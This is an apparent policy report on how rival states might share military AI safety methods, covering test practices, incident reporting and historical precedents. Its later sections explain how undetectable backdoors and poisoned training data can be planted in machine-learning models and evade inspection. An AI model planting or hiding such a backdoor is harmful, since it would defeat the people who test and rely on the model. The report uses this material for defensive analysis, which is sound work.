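Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard example of a safety technique that also made AI more useful. People rate an AI system's outputs, and developers train the system to produce outputs that would get higher ratings. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) notes that search engines, advertising and machine translation all use human feedback to improve their results. RAND points out that the technique can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. A military planning assistant that learned from officers' ratings would be better at following orders, whether to hold fire or to plan a surprise attack.

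*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues more generally that techniques for controlling an AI system's behaviour in fine detail may lower the risk that it acts against people's wishes but raise the risk that people misuse it. The donor shares safety methods to give the rival's commanders more control over their systems, so it has to accept that they may use that control against it.

Leakage can also be hard to predict. Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of AI models, largely to provide evidence that the models are safe. According to RAND, their discoveries have in a few cases inspired designs that were no safer but needed fewer resources, which would help Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips. An official who reviewed a paper on such a discovery before release could easily miss its military value, because nobody would have thought of the new design yet.

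Robustness against deception is the hardest case for a donor, because safety specialists and weapons designers both want it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) treats deceptive inputs as a source of risk that testers should look for. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that finds targets in radar images, lists resistance to deception and jamming as a performance goal alongside accuracy. A donor that teaches its rival to see through decoys loses the protection of its own decoys.

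The donor can separate some of this knowledge according to what causes a recogniser to fail. It could share a procedure for testing against snow, dust and camera shake, which affect everyone, and withhold what it knows about decoys, some of which it may plan to use. The rival's recogniser would still improve, but the donor would keep its best means of hiding from it. For nuclear early warning, the donor might want to share more, since an intruder who fooled the rival's sensors could start a war.

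### Techniques that mainly restrain

Some techniques are useful mostly for restricting what a system does. An authorisation lock checks for a valid order before a weapon can fire. A geographic limit compares the system's position with a stored map and blocks it from sailing or firing outside the permitted area. An abort function ends a mission on command or when the system detects a fault. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers support functions of this kind, including automatic disengagement and reverting to an earlier version of the software. Logging records sensor detections, the software's outputs and the crew's orders so investigators can find out what went wrong.

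None of these makes a recogniser more accurate or a missile faster. A donor can usually explain them without describing its own systems, although American officials worried that their nuclear locks were an exception. The table gives rough judgements for the recogniser and the patrol boats.

| Technique | Capability leakage | Vulnerability exposure | Intelligence about the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
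| Correcting confidence scores | High if missiles are scarce | Low | Low |
| Training against decoys | High | High if the donor uses its own decoys as examples | Some |
| Human feedback for planning tools | High | Low | High if the examples come from real plans |
| Authorisation lock | Low | Some if the donor uses the same design | Low |
| Geographic limit | Low | Low | High if it comes with the donor's maps |
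| Abort function | Low | High if it reveals the donor's own signals | Low |
| Logging | Some, because logs can become training data | Low | Low unless the donor shares its logs |

Even a measure that only restrains a system can lead to risk compensation. For example, a navy that trusts the geographic limit on its boats might send them closer to a disputed line.

Developers can also restrain a system by removing some of its abilities. "Machine unlearning" suppresses a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that this can make models substantially safer, though they lose some legitimate uses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes many techniques for limiting a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence, but warns that they are not always reliable or competitive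 in practice. A military might accept a logistics planner with no knowledge of pathogens, but it is much less likely to weaken a cyberweapon because a rival recommends it.

Commanders are most likely to accept restraints that serve their own purposes, such as locks and abort functions, and a capable military may already have these.

### Is reliability itself a military capability?

Some analysts would reject most of these distinctions because they regard reliability as a large part of military power. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) argues that AI was until recently too weak for many military tasks, but that lack of trust will increasingly limit its use. It predicts that the "decisive edge" will go to whoever can field systems they can rely on. On this view, a donor that helps a rival trust its own AI gives away the advantage both sides are competing for.

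Military definitions of assurance cover both safety and effectiveness. Kapusta and colleagues define it as grounds for confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, and they count damage to the mission as a kind of harm. Their framework is also meant to help the Pentagon field AI faster. In 1991, a timing fault in a Patriot battery's software caused it to miss a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Fixing the fault would have protected those soldiers by making the battery better at intercepting missiles.

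There is weaker evidence that trust determines whether militaries use AI. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators refuse AI they don't trust, but they also report that American forces used Maven and the AI model Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign against Iran. The Pentagon did this without the independent testing that Kane and Chaudhry consider necessary. A government in a hurry may field AI whether or not anyone has shown it to be reliable. If a rival would do the same, helping it with testing would improve its weapons without affecting whether it uses them. Both publications also call for Washington to spend more on testing, and presenting safety as a source of military strength helps their case.

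The better reply is that separability is a matter of degree. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* proposes judging research by the balance between its effects on safety and on capabilities. It advises safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead of accuracy, since improving accuracy clearly advances general capabilities. That advice is sensible for a chatbot, but the example of the ten missiles shows that calibration can have a larger military effect in a weapon. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that if safety metrics rise with capability, developers can present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. It recommends looking for safety metrics that don't.

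A donor needs to compare the expected loss that sharing a technique avoids with the expected loss it creates. In the patrol boat example, an accidental clash would cause a loss of $1,000 billion, and the chance of a deliberate war is 3 per cent. If a geographic limit cuts the chance of a clash by 0.5 percentage points but adds $20 billion to the donor's losses in a war, sharing it avoids $5 billion in expected losses and creates $0.6 billion, a ratio of about eight to one. If better resistance to jamming cuts the chance of a clash by only 0.1 points and adds $100 billion to the donor's losses in a war, sharing it avoids $1 billion and creates $3 billion. Both techniques improve safety and help the rival fight, but on these figures only the geographic limit is worth sharing. The figures leave out exposed vulnerabilities and lost intelligence, which could reverse the result.

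### Questions for judging a technique

*Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that technical papers on controlling AI include a short assessment of how people might misuse the work. A donor could do the same for each technique before sharing it, by asking:

- Does the technique help when the rival's commanders have deliberately chosen to attack, or mainly when something has gone wrong?
- Could the rival's engineers use it to improve other weapons?
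- Can the donor explain it without examples from its own systems?
- Would it defeat a decoy, jammer or other countermeasure that the donor relies on?
- Could the rival work out from it where, when or against whom the donor expects to fight?
- Does the rival already have something as good?
- Would the rival's commanders actually use it?

The donor's engineers can answer the questions about its own systems. The donor will need intelligence officers to answer the questions about the rival's engineers and commanders, and those answers will be less certain.

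## Which methods could be shared, from general principles to test data?

A donor could share anything from an agreed definition to the software inside its weapons. The table sorts these possibilities into six levels, from least to most detailed, and mainly uses autonomous patrol boats as the example. The entries are rough judgements.

| Level | Military example | Benefit to the recipient | Likely leak | Trust required |
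|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles and vocabulary | An agreed meaning of "human control" over a boat's guns | Fewer misunderstandings in a crisis | Almost nothing | Very little |
| Policies and approval procedures | A list of who must approve an autonomous weapon, and on what evidence | A model for stopping weapons that aren't ready | A little about the donor's priorities | Little |
| Test methods and metrics | A procedure for checking that boats hold fire when a coastguard ship crosses their path | Months of work saved | Testing skills that also improve weapons | Some, though the recipient can try the method itself |
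| Summary results | The share of trial encounters in which the boats held fire | A standard for comparison | How good the boats are, and perhaps where they are weak | More, because the recipient can't check the figures |
| Failure data | An explanation of why a boat lost its position and crossed a border | Warning of a fault it hasn't met yet | Weaknesses that an enemy could trigger | High |
| Raw test data, software and models | Sensor recordings from trials, or the navigation software | The ability to repeat the tests or copy the system | Nearly everything | Very high, even between allies |

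A shared vocabulary is useful because two militaries can't compare accidents until they agree on what counts as one. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, recalled that American and Chinese experts had been "talking past each other" about autonomous weapons until both sides put their definitions in print. A definition that China gave to UN weapons talks in 2018 required, among other things, that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A patrol boat with an off switch would not have counted, so a promise to report accidents with "autonomous weapons" would have meant very different things in Washington and Beijing.

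Progress on definitions has been slow. According to China Daily, experts in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported a year later that the two sides hadn't finalised a glossary they both accepted. Both accounts may be true, since Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, thought understanding why definitions differed mattered more than agreeing on them.

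### The 22 practices

The fullest attempt to agree on test methods across rival states is a white paper that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed in December 2024. According to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), they discussed and revised it for nearly two years in a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between academics and former officials). Some participants in earlier meetings came from Russia, and some were former diplomats, soldiers or intelligence officers.

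In May 2024, DefenseScoop described what appear to be the same talks. A former American official said that the Chinese participants had preferred to discuss broad principles, so the Americans introduced scenarios. In one, an imaginary country's weapon kills another country's pilot because its algorithm goes wrong. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe a government that called this an accident unless it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness. The official thought this had persuaded the Chinese to discuss details. The American team also met Pentagon officials before the May session in Thailand and planned to brief them afterwards.

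The longer text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), lists 22 practices. Ten concern design and development, and include involving testers from the start, using data from conditions close to real operations, and finding out whether crews can supervise the system under those conditions. Five concern deployment, and include testing a system again before it moves to a new environment, using "red teams" to look for errors that its designers did not foresee, and taking special care with systems that keep learning in service. The other seven are for governments, which should share lessons learned, consider standards for investigating serious accidents, and publish parts of their testing procedures.

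An air force could apply much of this to its target recogniser immediately, but none of the practices contains a number. Under the practices, developers who put generative AI into weapons should keep errors within "negligible limits", which they have to define themselves. Five of the seven practices for governments are to "consider" something. The practice on accidents doesn't specify how serious an accident must be for it to apply, whether anyone from outside the country should investigate, or how much the government should disclose.

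The experts had trouble with numbers when they discussed acceptable error rates. The former official remembered a Chinese official asking for "a 75% safety level". When the Americans asked whether he would accept a 25% risk of an accident, the Chinese official, possibly joking, suggested that the result might be one dead American.

A shared test still works if each side sets its own limit, and rivals could also share a way to work out how many trials that limit requires. Suppose a patrol boat holds fire in all of n independent trials, each representative of the encounters it will have at sea. Its testers can then be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below p, where

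(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Testers need 299 trials without a failure to show that the boat wrongly opens fire in fewer than 1 per cent of encounters, and about 3,000 to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. A navy that had run only 300 perfect trials would not have enough evidence to claim a rate below 0.1 per cent.

No government appears to have publicly adopted the 22 practices. Four months after the experts finished, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) called for a risk-based testing system but did not mention their work. The Department of Defense has cleared its February 2025 testing guidebook for unlimited public release. The experts wanted this kind of openness, but there is no sign that they prompted it. About a third of the countries at a February 2026 summit endorsed a declaration on military AI, but China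 and the United States did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The United States also missed three days of UN discussions on military AI in Geneva that June, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). The practices may have influenced officials through private briefings, but outsiders can't judge whether they did.

### What a useful failure report contains

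A failure report is useful to another military if it explains the cause well enough for that military to look for the same fault in its own systems. American auditors published such an explanation within a year of the 1991 timing fault in a Patriot battery. The battery's software counted time in tenths of a second, and a binary computer can't store one-tenth exactly, so the error grew for as long as the battery stayed switched on. After 100 hours it was about a third of a second, in which a Scud missile travels more than half a kilometre, so the battery looked for the Scud in the wrong place. Engineers anywhere could use this explanation to check whether their own software's timing drifts when it runs for days.

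A report on an AI system would also need to say which version of the model failed, what task it was doing and in what conditions, what the crew expected, and whether they could have stopped it. It should explain what the training data lacked, how investigators established the cause, and how they tested the repair. Near misses are worth including because they are more common than accidents and can have the same causes.

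Someone also has to decide how the reporting will work. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven choices:

- the purpose of the system
- who sends and who receives the reports
- which types of incident they cover
- whether they include events that could have caused harm but did not
- how to enforce reporting
- whether those who report stay anonymous
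- what happens after a report arrives

Wei and Heim write about general-purpose AI, but a military exchange would face the same choices. States would probably find it hardest to agree on who receives the reports, because officers who would report a fault to their own safety board may refuse if the report then goes to an enemy.

How useful an incident report remains after sensitive details are removed depends on what caused the failure. On 9 November 1979, computers at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet nuclear attack. Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning and at least ten fighters took off, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The cause was a simulated attack that had got into the live warning system. The lesson that test software should never run on a computer connected to the live system would have helped Soviet engineers without revealing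 anything about American radars.

A report on the Soviet false alarm of 1983 would be much harder to edit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000), Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected off clouds as the trails of five incoming missiles. Another country's engineers would want to know which positions of the sun and the satellite caused the error, but so would an attacker, because those positions would show when Soviet commanders had least reason to trust their satellites. Without those details, satellite designers would learn only to watch out for reflections.

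Military AI will produce some failures that a state can safely explain to a rival and others that it cannot. If a state's system for recognising launchers turned out to be detecting sand, the state could safely explain that testers discovered this by moving the launchers to a car park. It could not safely reveal which camouflage netting defeats the system.

Removing names and places from an accident report may not make it anonymous if accidents are rare. If a navy loses only one boat in a year and its rival has satellite pictures of the wreck, the rival will know which boat the report describes. Several countries could pool their reports and publish them in batches a year or two later, which would make it harder to match reports to accidents. But developers update AI systems so often that a lesson about one version might arrive too late to help with similar versions elsewhere.

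### Why states hide failures

Officers may hide failures because they fear for their careers, and governments may hide them to avoid looking weak. Civil aviation has made much progress on the first problem. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines. The United States then set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA rather than the aviation regulator. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally doesn't punish pilots for honest mistakes that they report.

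Countries also investigate civil accidents together. When a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part because international rules give a role to the country that designed the aircraft. They helped recover the cockpit recording at their laboratory in Washington. Three years later, China still had not published a final report.

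Those rules don't cover military aircraft. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop expected neither China nor the United States to let the other lead an investigation into a military accident. The Track II participants therefore tried to write standards that each country could apply to its own investigations. Each country would need to trust the other's investigators to find the cause, and trust that the weapon would stay out of service until engineers had fixed it.

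Aviation has two other advantages. American and Chinese airlines fly many of the same aircraft, so a fault one finds may be present in the other's fleet. Rival navies write their own software, so a fix for an American boat would be no use on a Chinese one, although both might contain the same type of mistake. An airline also has little reason to fear that a competitor will use its accident reports to bring down its planes.

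A military can benefit from disclosing some faults in its AI systems. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, propose that governments exchange the results of evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave badly. They argue that if a known fault later causes an incident, a government that has already disclosed it will be more credible when it blames a malfunction.

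A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a patrol boat rams a foreign ship, and the ship's government at first sees a 20 per cent chance that it was an accident. The boat's owner had previously disclosed a steering fault. About 60 per cent of accidental rammings would look like the result of that fault, but only 10 per cent of deliberate ones would. If this one does, the probability of an accident rises to

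(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60 per cent

An attacker could exploit this by disclosing a fault and then imitating it. If 60 per cent of deliberate rammings also looked like the fault, the probability would stay at 20 per cent. Disclosure therefore helps most when the fault is hard to fake or leaves evidence that outsiders can examine.

### The Year 2000 centre

American and Russian officers have sat together before to guard against software faults. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Experts were mainly worried that this would make an early-warning system report an attack that wasn't happening, leaving leaders only six to ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Few thought it would launch a missile.

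On 30 December 1999, the United States and Russia opened a temporary $4.5 million centre in Colorado, which they planned to run until 15 January. Each shift had three American officers, three Russian officers and two translators. If American sensors detected a launch, the officers would consult each other and report to Moscow over a dedicated telephone line. They would share only seven facts, including the time of lift-off, the direction of flight and the place of impact.

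The Russians saw processed signals but not the raw data (The Washington Times, 1999), so the Americans could share live results with a rival without revealing the sensors behind them. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, asked whom the Russians would believe if their own system showed an attack and staff at an American air base told them there was none. The centre is good evidence that rivals can set up such an exchange, but since nothing happened over the new year to answer Blair's question, it is weak evidence that the exchange would work in a crisis.

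Russia contributed no electronic warning data, though its officers could pass on information by telephone. According to the Los Angeles Times, some analysts suspected that Moscow was hiding how far its warning system had decayed. The state with the worse equipment thus had the stronger reason for secrecy, even though it had more to gain from an exchange.

The Pentagon went further than sharing data. It spent $10 million to keep Russian weapons computers from misreading the date. This direct help with a rival's military software seems to have been acceptable for reasons that rarely apply to AI. Both countries' computers had the same fault, both countries knew exactly when it would appear, and correcting it only kept the computers working as before.

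The two governments wanted to follow the temporary centre with a permanent one in Moscow, to reduce the danger from false warnings, and signed The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) that June. Cole's *Strategic Weapons* (2000) noted that each country would send launch data without identifying the source, and might make some of it less precise for security. That dealt with much of the secrecy problem, but the plan still stalled. In 2008 lawyers were meeting in Moscow because the governments had never settled who would pay taxes and who would be liable for damage, according to the State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008). The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance* described the centre as "non-operational". Whether or not the legal disputes were an excuse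 for one side or both, governments that badly wanted the centre could presumably have resolved them in eight years.

### Safe but useless, or useful but impossible?

Methods at the very bottom of the scale are safe to share but largely useless, while those at the very top are useful but practically impossible to share. Two governments could endorse a principle of human control without changing a single weapon, and neither will give the other the models that run its weapons.

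Between general principles and test data, more detail isn't always more useful. The lesson of the 1979 false alarm fits in one sentence, whereas thousands of hours of recordings from a donor's sensors might be little use to a military with different sensors. The donor can also choose how much to reveal within a level. Suppose its recogniser finds 95 per cent of launchers in the desert and 60 per cent in snow, and a rival has 100 launchers. If the rival knows only the average and divides its launchers equally between desert and snow, the donor finds 77 or 78. If the rival knows both figures, it can move all its launchers into the snow, and the donor finds 60. The donor could instead report that detection fell by more than a third in a type of terrain that was missing from the training data. That would warn the rival's testers about gaps in their own data without revealing where to hide launchers.

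Trust doesn't rise steadily with specificity either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that nuclear inspectors could distinguish two identical-looking missiles by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. AI systems allow no comparable measurement, so a rival can't check a test score, but it can check a test method by trying it on its own system. This makes methods easier to share than results, and it favours sharing hazard categories, test protocols and public benchmarks, which fall between general principles and test data.

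Hazard categories are an agreed list of the ways a system can go wrong. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre, suggests organising talks around misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. Testers would need finer categories, such as a boat losing track of its position, mistaking a civilian ship for a target or failing to stop when ordered. Governments could then exchange the number of failures in each category without describing individual failures. If two navies both had trouble with boats failing to stop, they would have a reason to discuss how to test for it.

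A test protocol for that problem might specify when to send the order, how badly to jam the radio link and how many times to repeat the trial. It could also include the formula for failure-free trials.

Benchmarks are standard tests that anyone can run. Rajan and colleagues propose a voluntary international coalition to agree on benchmarks for how autonomous weapons behave and how well their performance should carry over to new settings. However, developers tend to tune their software to any test they can see in advance. One possible solution is to publish a program that generates random encounters between ships, instead of the encounters themselves. Two rival navies would first freeze their software. Each would then supply half of the random number that starts the program, sealing its half before seeing the other's, so that neither could predict the encounters. The program should generate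 only ship movements, not sensor images that could double as training data. Each navy would run the test at home and could still lie about the result, but it would know how its own boats had done.

### How cooperation could move up the scale

Rivals could start by exchanging failure data on accidents that are already public. Each side would describe an old case, such as the Patriot timing fault, on the same form, and the other would say whether that description would have enabled it to find the same problem in its own systems. They could then move on to retired systems, and to weapons in service only if those exchanges went well. If one side sent only trivial cases, the other could stop without losing much.

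In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue in which the two countries would, in phases, develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up incident notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. The notification channel proposed in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, would leave out slow problems, such as a gradual loss of accuracy. Testers often need to hear about those faults most, so routine exchanges would have to cover them.

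Shoker and colleagues proposed that governments exchange test results first. If the governments came to trust each other enough, they could also exchange questionnaires about their datasets and the prompts their red teams use. The proposal was meant for signatories of an American-led declaration on military AI, to which China had responded with its own initiative. The United States and China would probably do better to start with methods, since neither has much reason to believe the other's results.

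MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to limit official talks to a modest exchange of technical best practices, including on reliability failures. They point out that official talks in Geneva stalled in 2024, and recommend that each delegation combine senior officials with technical experts. An official without a testing background might not notice that a failure report had left out the cause.

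GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that international systems for civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew out of narrow, practical steps. The planned permanent warning centre in Moscow is a counterexample, because the successful temporary arrangement before it did not lead to a permanent one. Exchanging forms at existing meetings would avoid some of the disputes over tax and liability, because it would need no new building. A political crisis could still halt the exchange, as NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999 halted the American and Russian talks on what missile data to share.

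## Would a rival trust safety tools supplied by its adversary?

A rival would probably accept advice it could test for itself, but would have good reason to refuse finished AI software from an adversary. The software could contain a backdoor, a hidden feature that lets its maker alter, disable or observe a system. For some AI models, researchers have proved under standard assumptions that no practical inspection could find such a backdoor.

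### What the recipient fears

Suppose a donor offers software to a navy to help its autonomous patrol boats hold fire in tense encounters. The navy would worry about a hidden off switch, like the "kill switch" that Pakistan feared in American nuclear locks. One signal could stop every boat at the start of a war. The software might also secretly send the boats' positions to the donor.

Help with testing carries other dangers. A donor could supply test encounters that unsafe boats pass, or advice that leads the navy's engineers towards a weaker design. Cryptography has a precedent for the second danger. In BINUS University's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, the computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan cites Dual_EC_DRBG, a widely used random-number generator that turned out to have a backdoor. The weakness was in the published design, so engineers who followed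 the design built the weakness into their own software.

A donor that wants fewer accidents has little reason to rig a test, because the resulting accidents could hurt it too. Adding an off switch is more tempting, since it would do no harm in peacetime unless a fault or an intruder triggered it. So the recipient may believe that the donor wants to prevent accidents and still fear an off switch.

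Even slight suspicion of an off switch can justify refusing finished software. Suppose the donor's software would save the recipient $5 billion in expected losses from accidents, but an off switch would cost the recipient $1,000 billion in a war. If the chance of war is 3 per cent, the off switch has an expected cost of $30 billion, so the recipient should refuse the software if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that the switch exists. If its own engineers could write equally good software from the donor's written description for an extra $300 million, the recipient should choose that option once the chance of a switch exceeds 1 per cent.

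### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly find

Engineers can read an ordinary program line by line, although this is slow for a large one. They can't read a machine-learning model this way, because its parameters have no plain meaning. Testing doesn't solve the problem, because a backdoor can stay inactive in every situation the testers try. If it responded only to one exact 64-bit pattern, a computer trying a million patterns a second would need more than 580,000 years to try them all. Trials can show that a boat rarely fires by mistake in encounters like those at sea, but someone who holds the key to a backdoor can deliberately create an encounter that triggers it.

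In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly.

One version of their result applies to any model and relies on digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a message came from the holder of a secret key. A customer who can only run the model can't feasibly find a single input on which it behaves differently from a model without the backdoor. Even someone who has seen altered applications can't create new ones. But The Next Web (2022) explains that an engineer who examined the model's structure could notice the added mechanism.

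The other version can't be detected even by a full inspection of the model and its training data. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two relatively simple training methods, but left open whether it holds for other popular ones.

Both proofs assume that the untrusted supplier produces the model, that inspectors have limited computing power, and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. They mean that a clean inspection does not give the recipient enough reason to trust a model that an adversary trained. They are not evidence that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a weapon.

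The recipient could try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not work, since the signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work, but only if the recipient knows roughly how large a change the attacker will make, because too much noise would ruin the model's normal performance.

### Poisoned training data

A recipient that trains its own model still takes a risk if it uses the donor's data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in each, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

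In the main experiments, the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which is much simpler than causing a subtle targeting error. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The results undermine the idea that a tiny share of bad data must be harmless, but they don't show that someone could corrupt a target recogniser as easily.

A cautious recipient might train a trial model on the donor's data alone and look for strange behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that this check can miss such behaviour. They told a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. But when the researchers trained a model on those lists mixed with 100,000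 ordinary ones, it answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never in comparison prompts without the name.

They think this happened because the ordinary lists showed the model what was different about Michael's. They found a similar effect in a small program that reads handwritten digits, which is closer to a target recogniser. The recipient therefore has to test the final model as well as the data, and even then it will miss any trigger it doesn't try.

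*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers some reassurance by arguing that a defender can work out the rule that activates a backdoor if the backdoor entered the model only through the labels on its training data. The attacker's training procedure had to learn that rule from examples, so the defender can do the same. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender could not reconstruct.

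The defender needs full access to the model and as many examples of the trigger as the attacker used. A navy might have no examples until the donor had used the backdoor against it. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover backdoors planted through the random numbers used in training, as in the 2022 proof.

### American suspicion of Chinese AI

China could distrust an American safety tool in the way the United States already distrusts Chinese AI. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". It compared them with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Models are harder to trace than such equipment because users can download, adapt and rename them.

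In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling federal civilian agencies to remove products from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reported that the department's concerns included servers in China and the possibility that the Chinese authorities could access sensitive data. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed "overstretching of the concept of national security". *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek, but leaves private businesses free to use them.

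In the CNAS report *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) argues that the most significant risks come from China's political system. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist the country's intelligence services, so a Chinese company can't credibly promise to refuse. Remler also reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

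That is a good reason to keep such agents away from sensitive work, but it is weak evidence of sabotage, since a careless developer could create the same vulnerability. Security also varies among Chinese models. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 may resist hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" when NIST, the American standards agency, announced CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models. A Chinese officer could say the same about American safety software. According to Remler, Chinese military commentators argued in 2023 that Western AI systems reflected Western political values and could subtly influence their users.

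Suspicion doesn't always stop people from using a rival's technology, however. The House committees found that American companies widely use Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models by querying them on a huge scale. Businesses on both sides seem willing to accept some risk for a large commercial benefit. A military has more to lose from a backdoor and may see less immediate benefit in a safety tool.

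### Ways to reduce the distrust

The donor can avoid raising many of these fears by sharing a specification (a precise description of what a tool should do) and letting the recipient build the tool, as Russia did with its warhead-monitoring system, TOBOS. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* gives cryptography as another precedent, where countries agreed on international standards but kept their own secure implementations.

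This approach keeps the donor's code out of the recipient's systems, but the donor's advice could still be bad. The recipient can check a test procedure by trying it on software with known faults. For example, its engineers could prepare 20 faulty versions of a patrol boat's software and count how many the procedure catches. But they can only include faults they have thought of, and militaries without good testers, which most need the help, would struggle to run the check at all.

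For ordinary software, such as a program that records test results, the donor can publish the source code, the human-readable instructions behind the program. The recipient's engineers can inspect the code and turn it into a working program with their own tools. If the build is reproducible, the same code always produces an identical program, so the engineers can confirm that the donor's version matches the code they inspected. They may still overlook a well-hidden flaw.

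Publishing the code reveals much less about a trained model, because the code doesn't show what the model learned. Repeating the training might not expose a backdoor either. If the donor had tampered with the random numbers used in training, a recipient that repeated the training exactly with those numbers would reproduce the backdoor. To prevent this, the recipient would have to supply its own random numbers or generate them jointly with the donor.

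Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a supplier could also prove it had carried out an agreed training method correctly. This would require considerably more computing than the training itself, and it works best when the supplier provides only computing power. Safety sharing mainly provides expertise, and a recipient that relies on the supplier's expertise may be unable to judge whether the agreed method was a good one.

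Joint development lets engineers from both sides examine each part as they build it. This checking works better if they start with the hardware and basic software that everything else depends on. But working so closely also gives each side chances to tamper with the product and learn about the other's systems. Rivals might accept these risks for a general testing tool, but probably not for weapon software.

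A neutral third party could build the tools or run the tests instead. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has developed a testing platform called Project Moonshot, which an international network of AI safety institutes used in a pilot exercise. A tester of military AI would need access to far more sensitive systems, and both rivals would have to believe it was neutral. They have reason to be careful, because from 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world.

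### What a machine-checked proof can guarantee

A mathematical proof can remove the need to trust the supplier, but only for properties that someone can state exactly. The donor supplies software with a proof that it has a certain property, and the recipient runs the proof through a checker, a program that verifies every step and rejects the proof if any step is false. If the recipient wrote the checker or inspected it thoroughly, it doesn't matter who produced the proof or why.

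This would suit the lock on a patrol boat's gun, where a proof might show that the firing circuit never closes without a valid code. A proof could also show that the boat stops whenever its navigation system places it outside a permitted area, but that wouldn't help if someone fed the system a false position. Neither proof would rule out an off switch unless the specification also listed everything that may stop the boat. To rule out a reporting channel, the specification would have to cover everything the boat may transmit.

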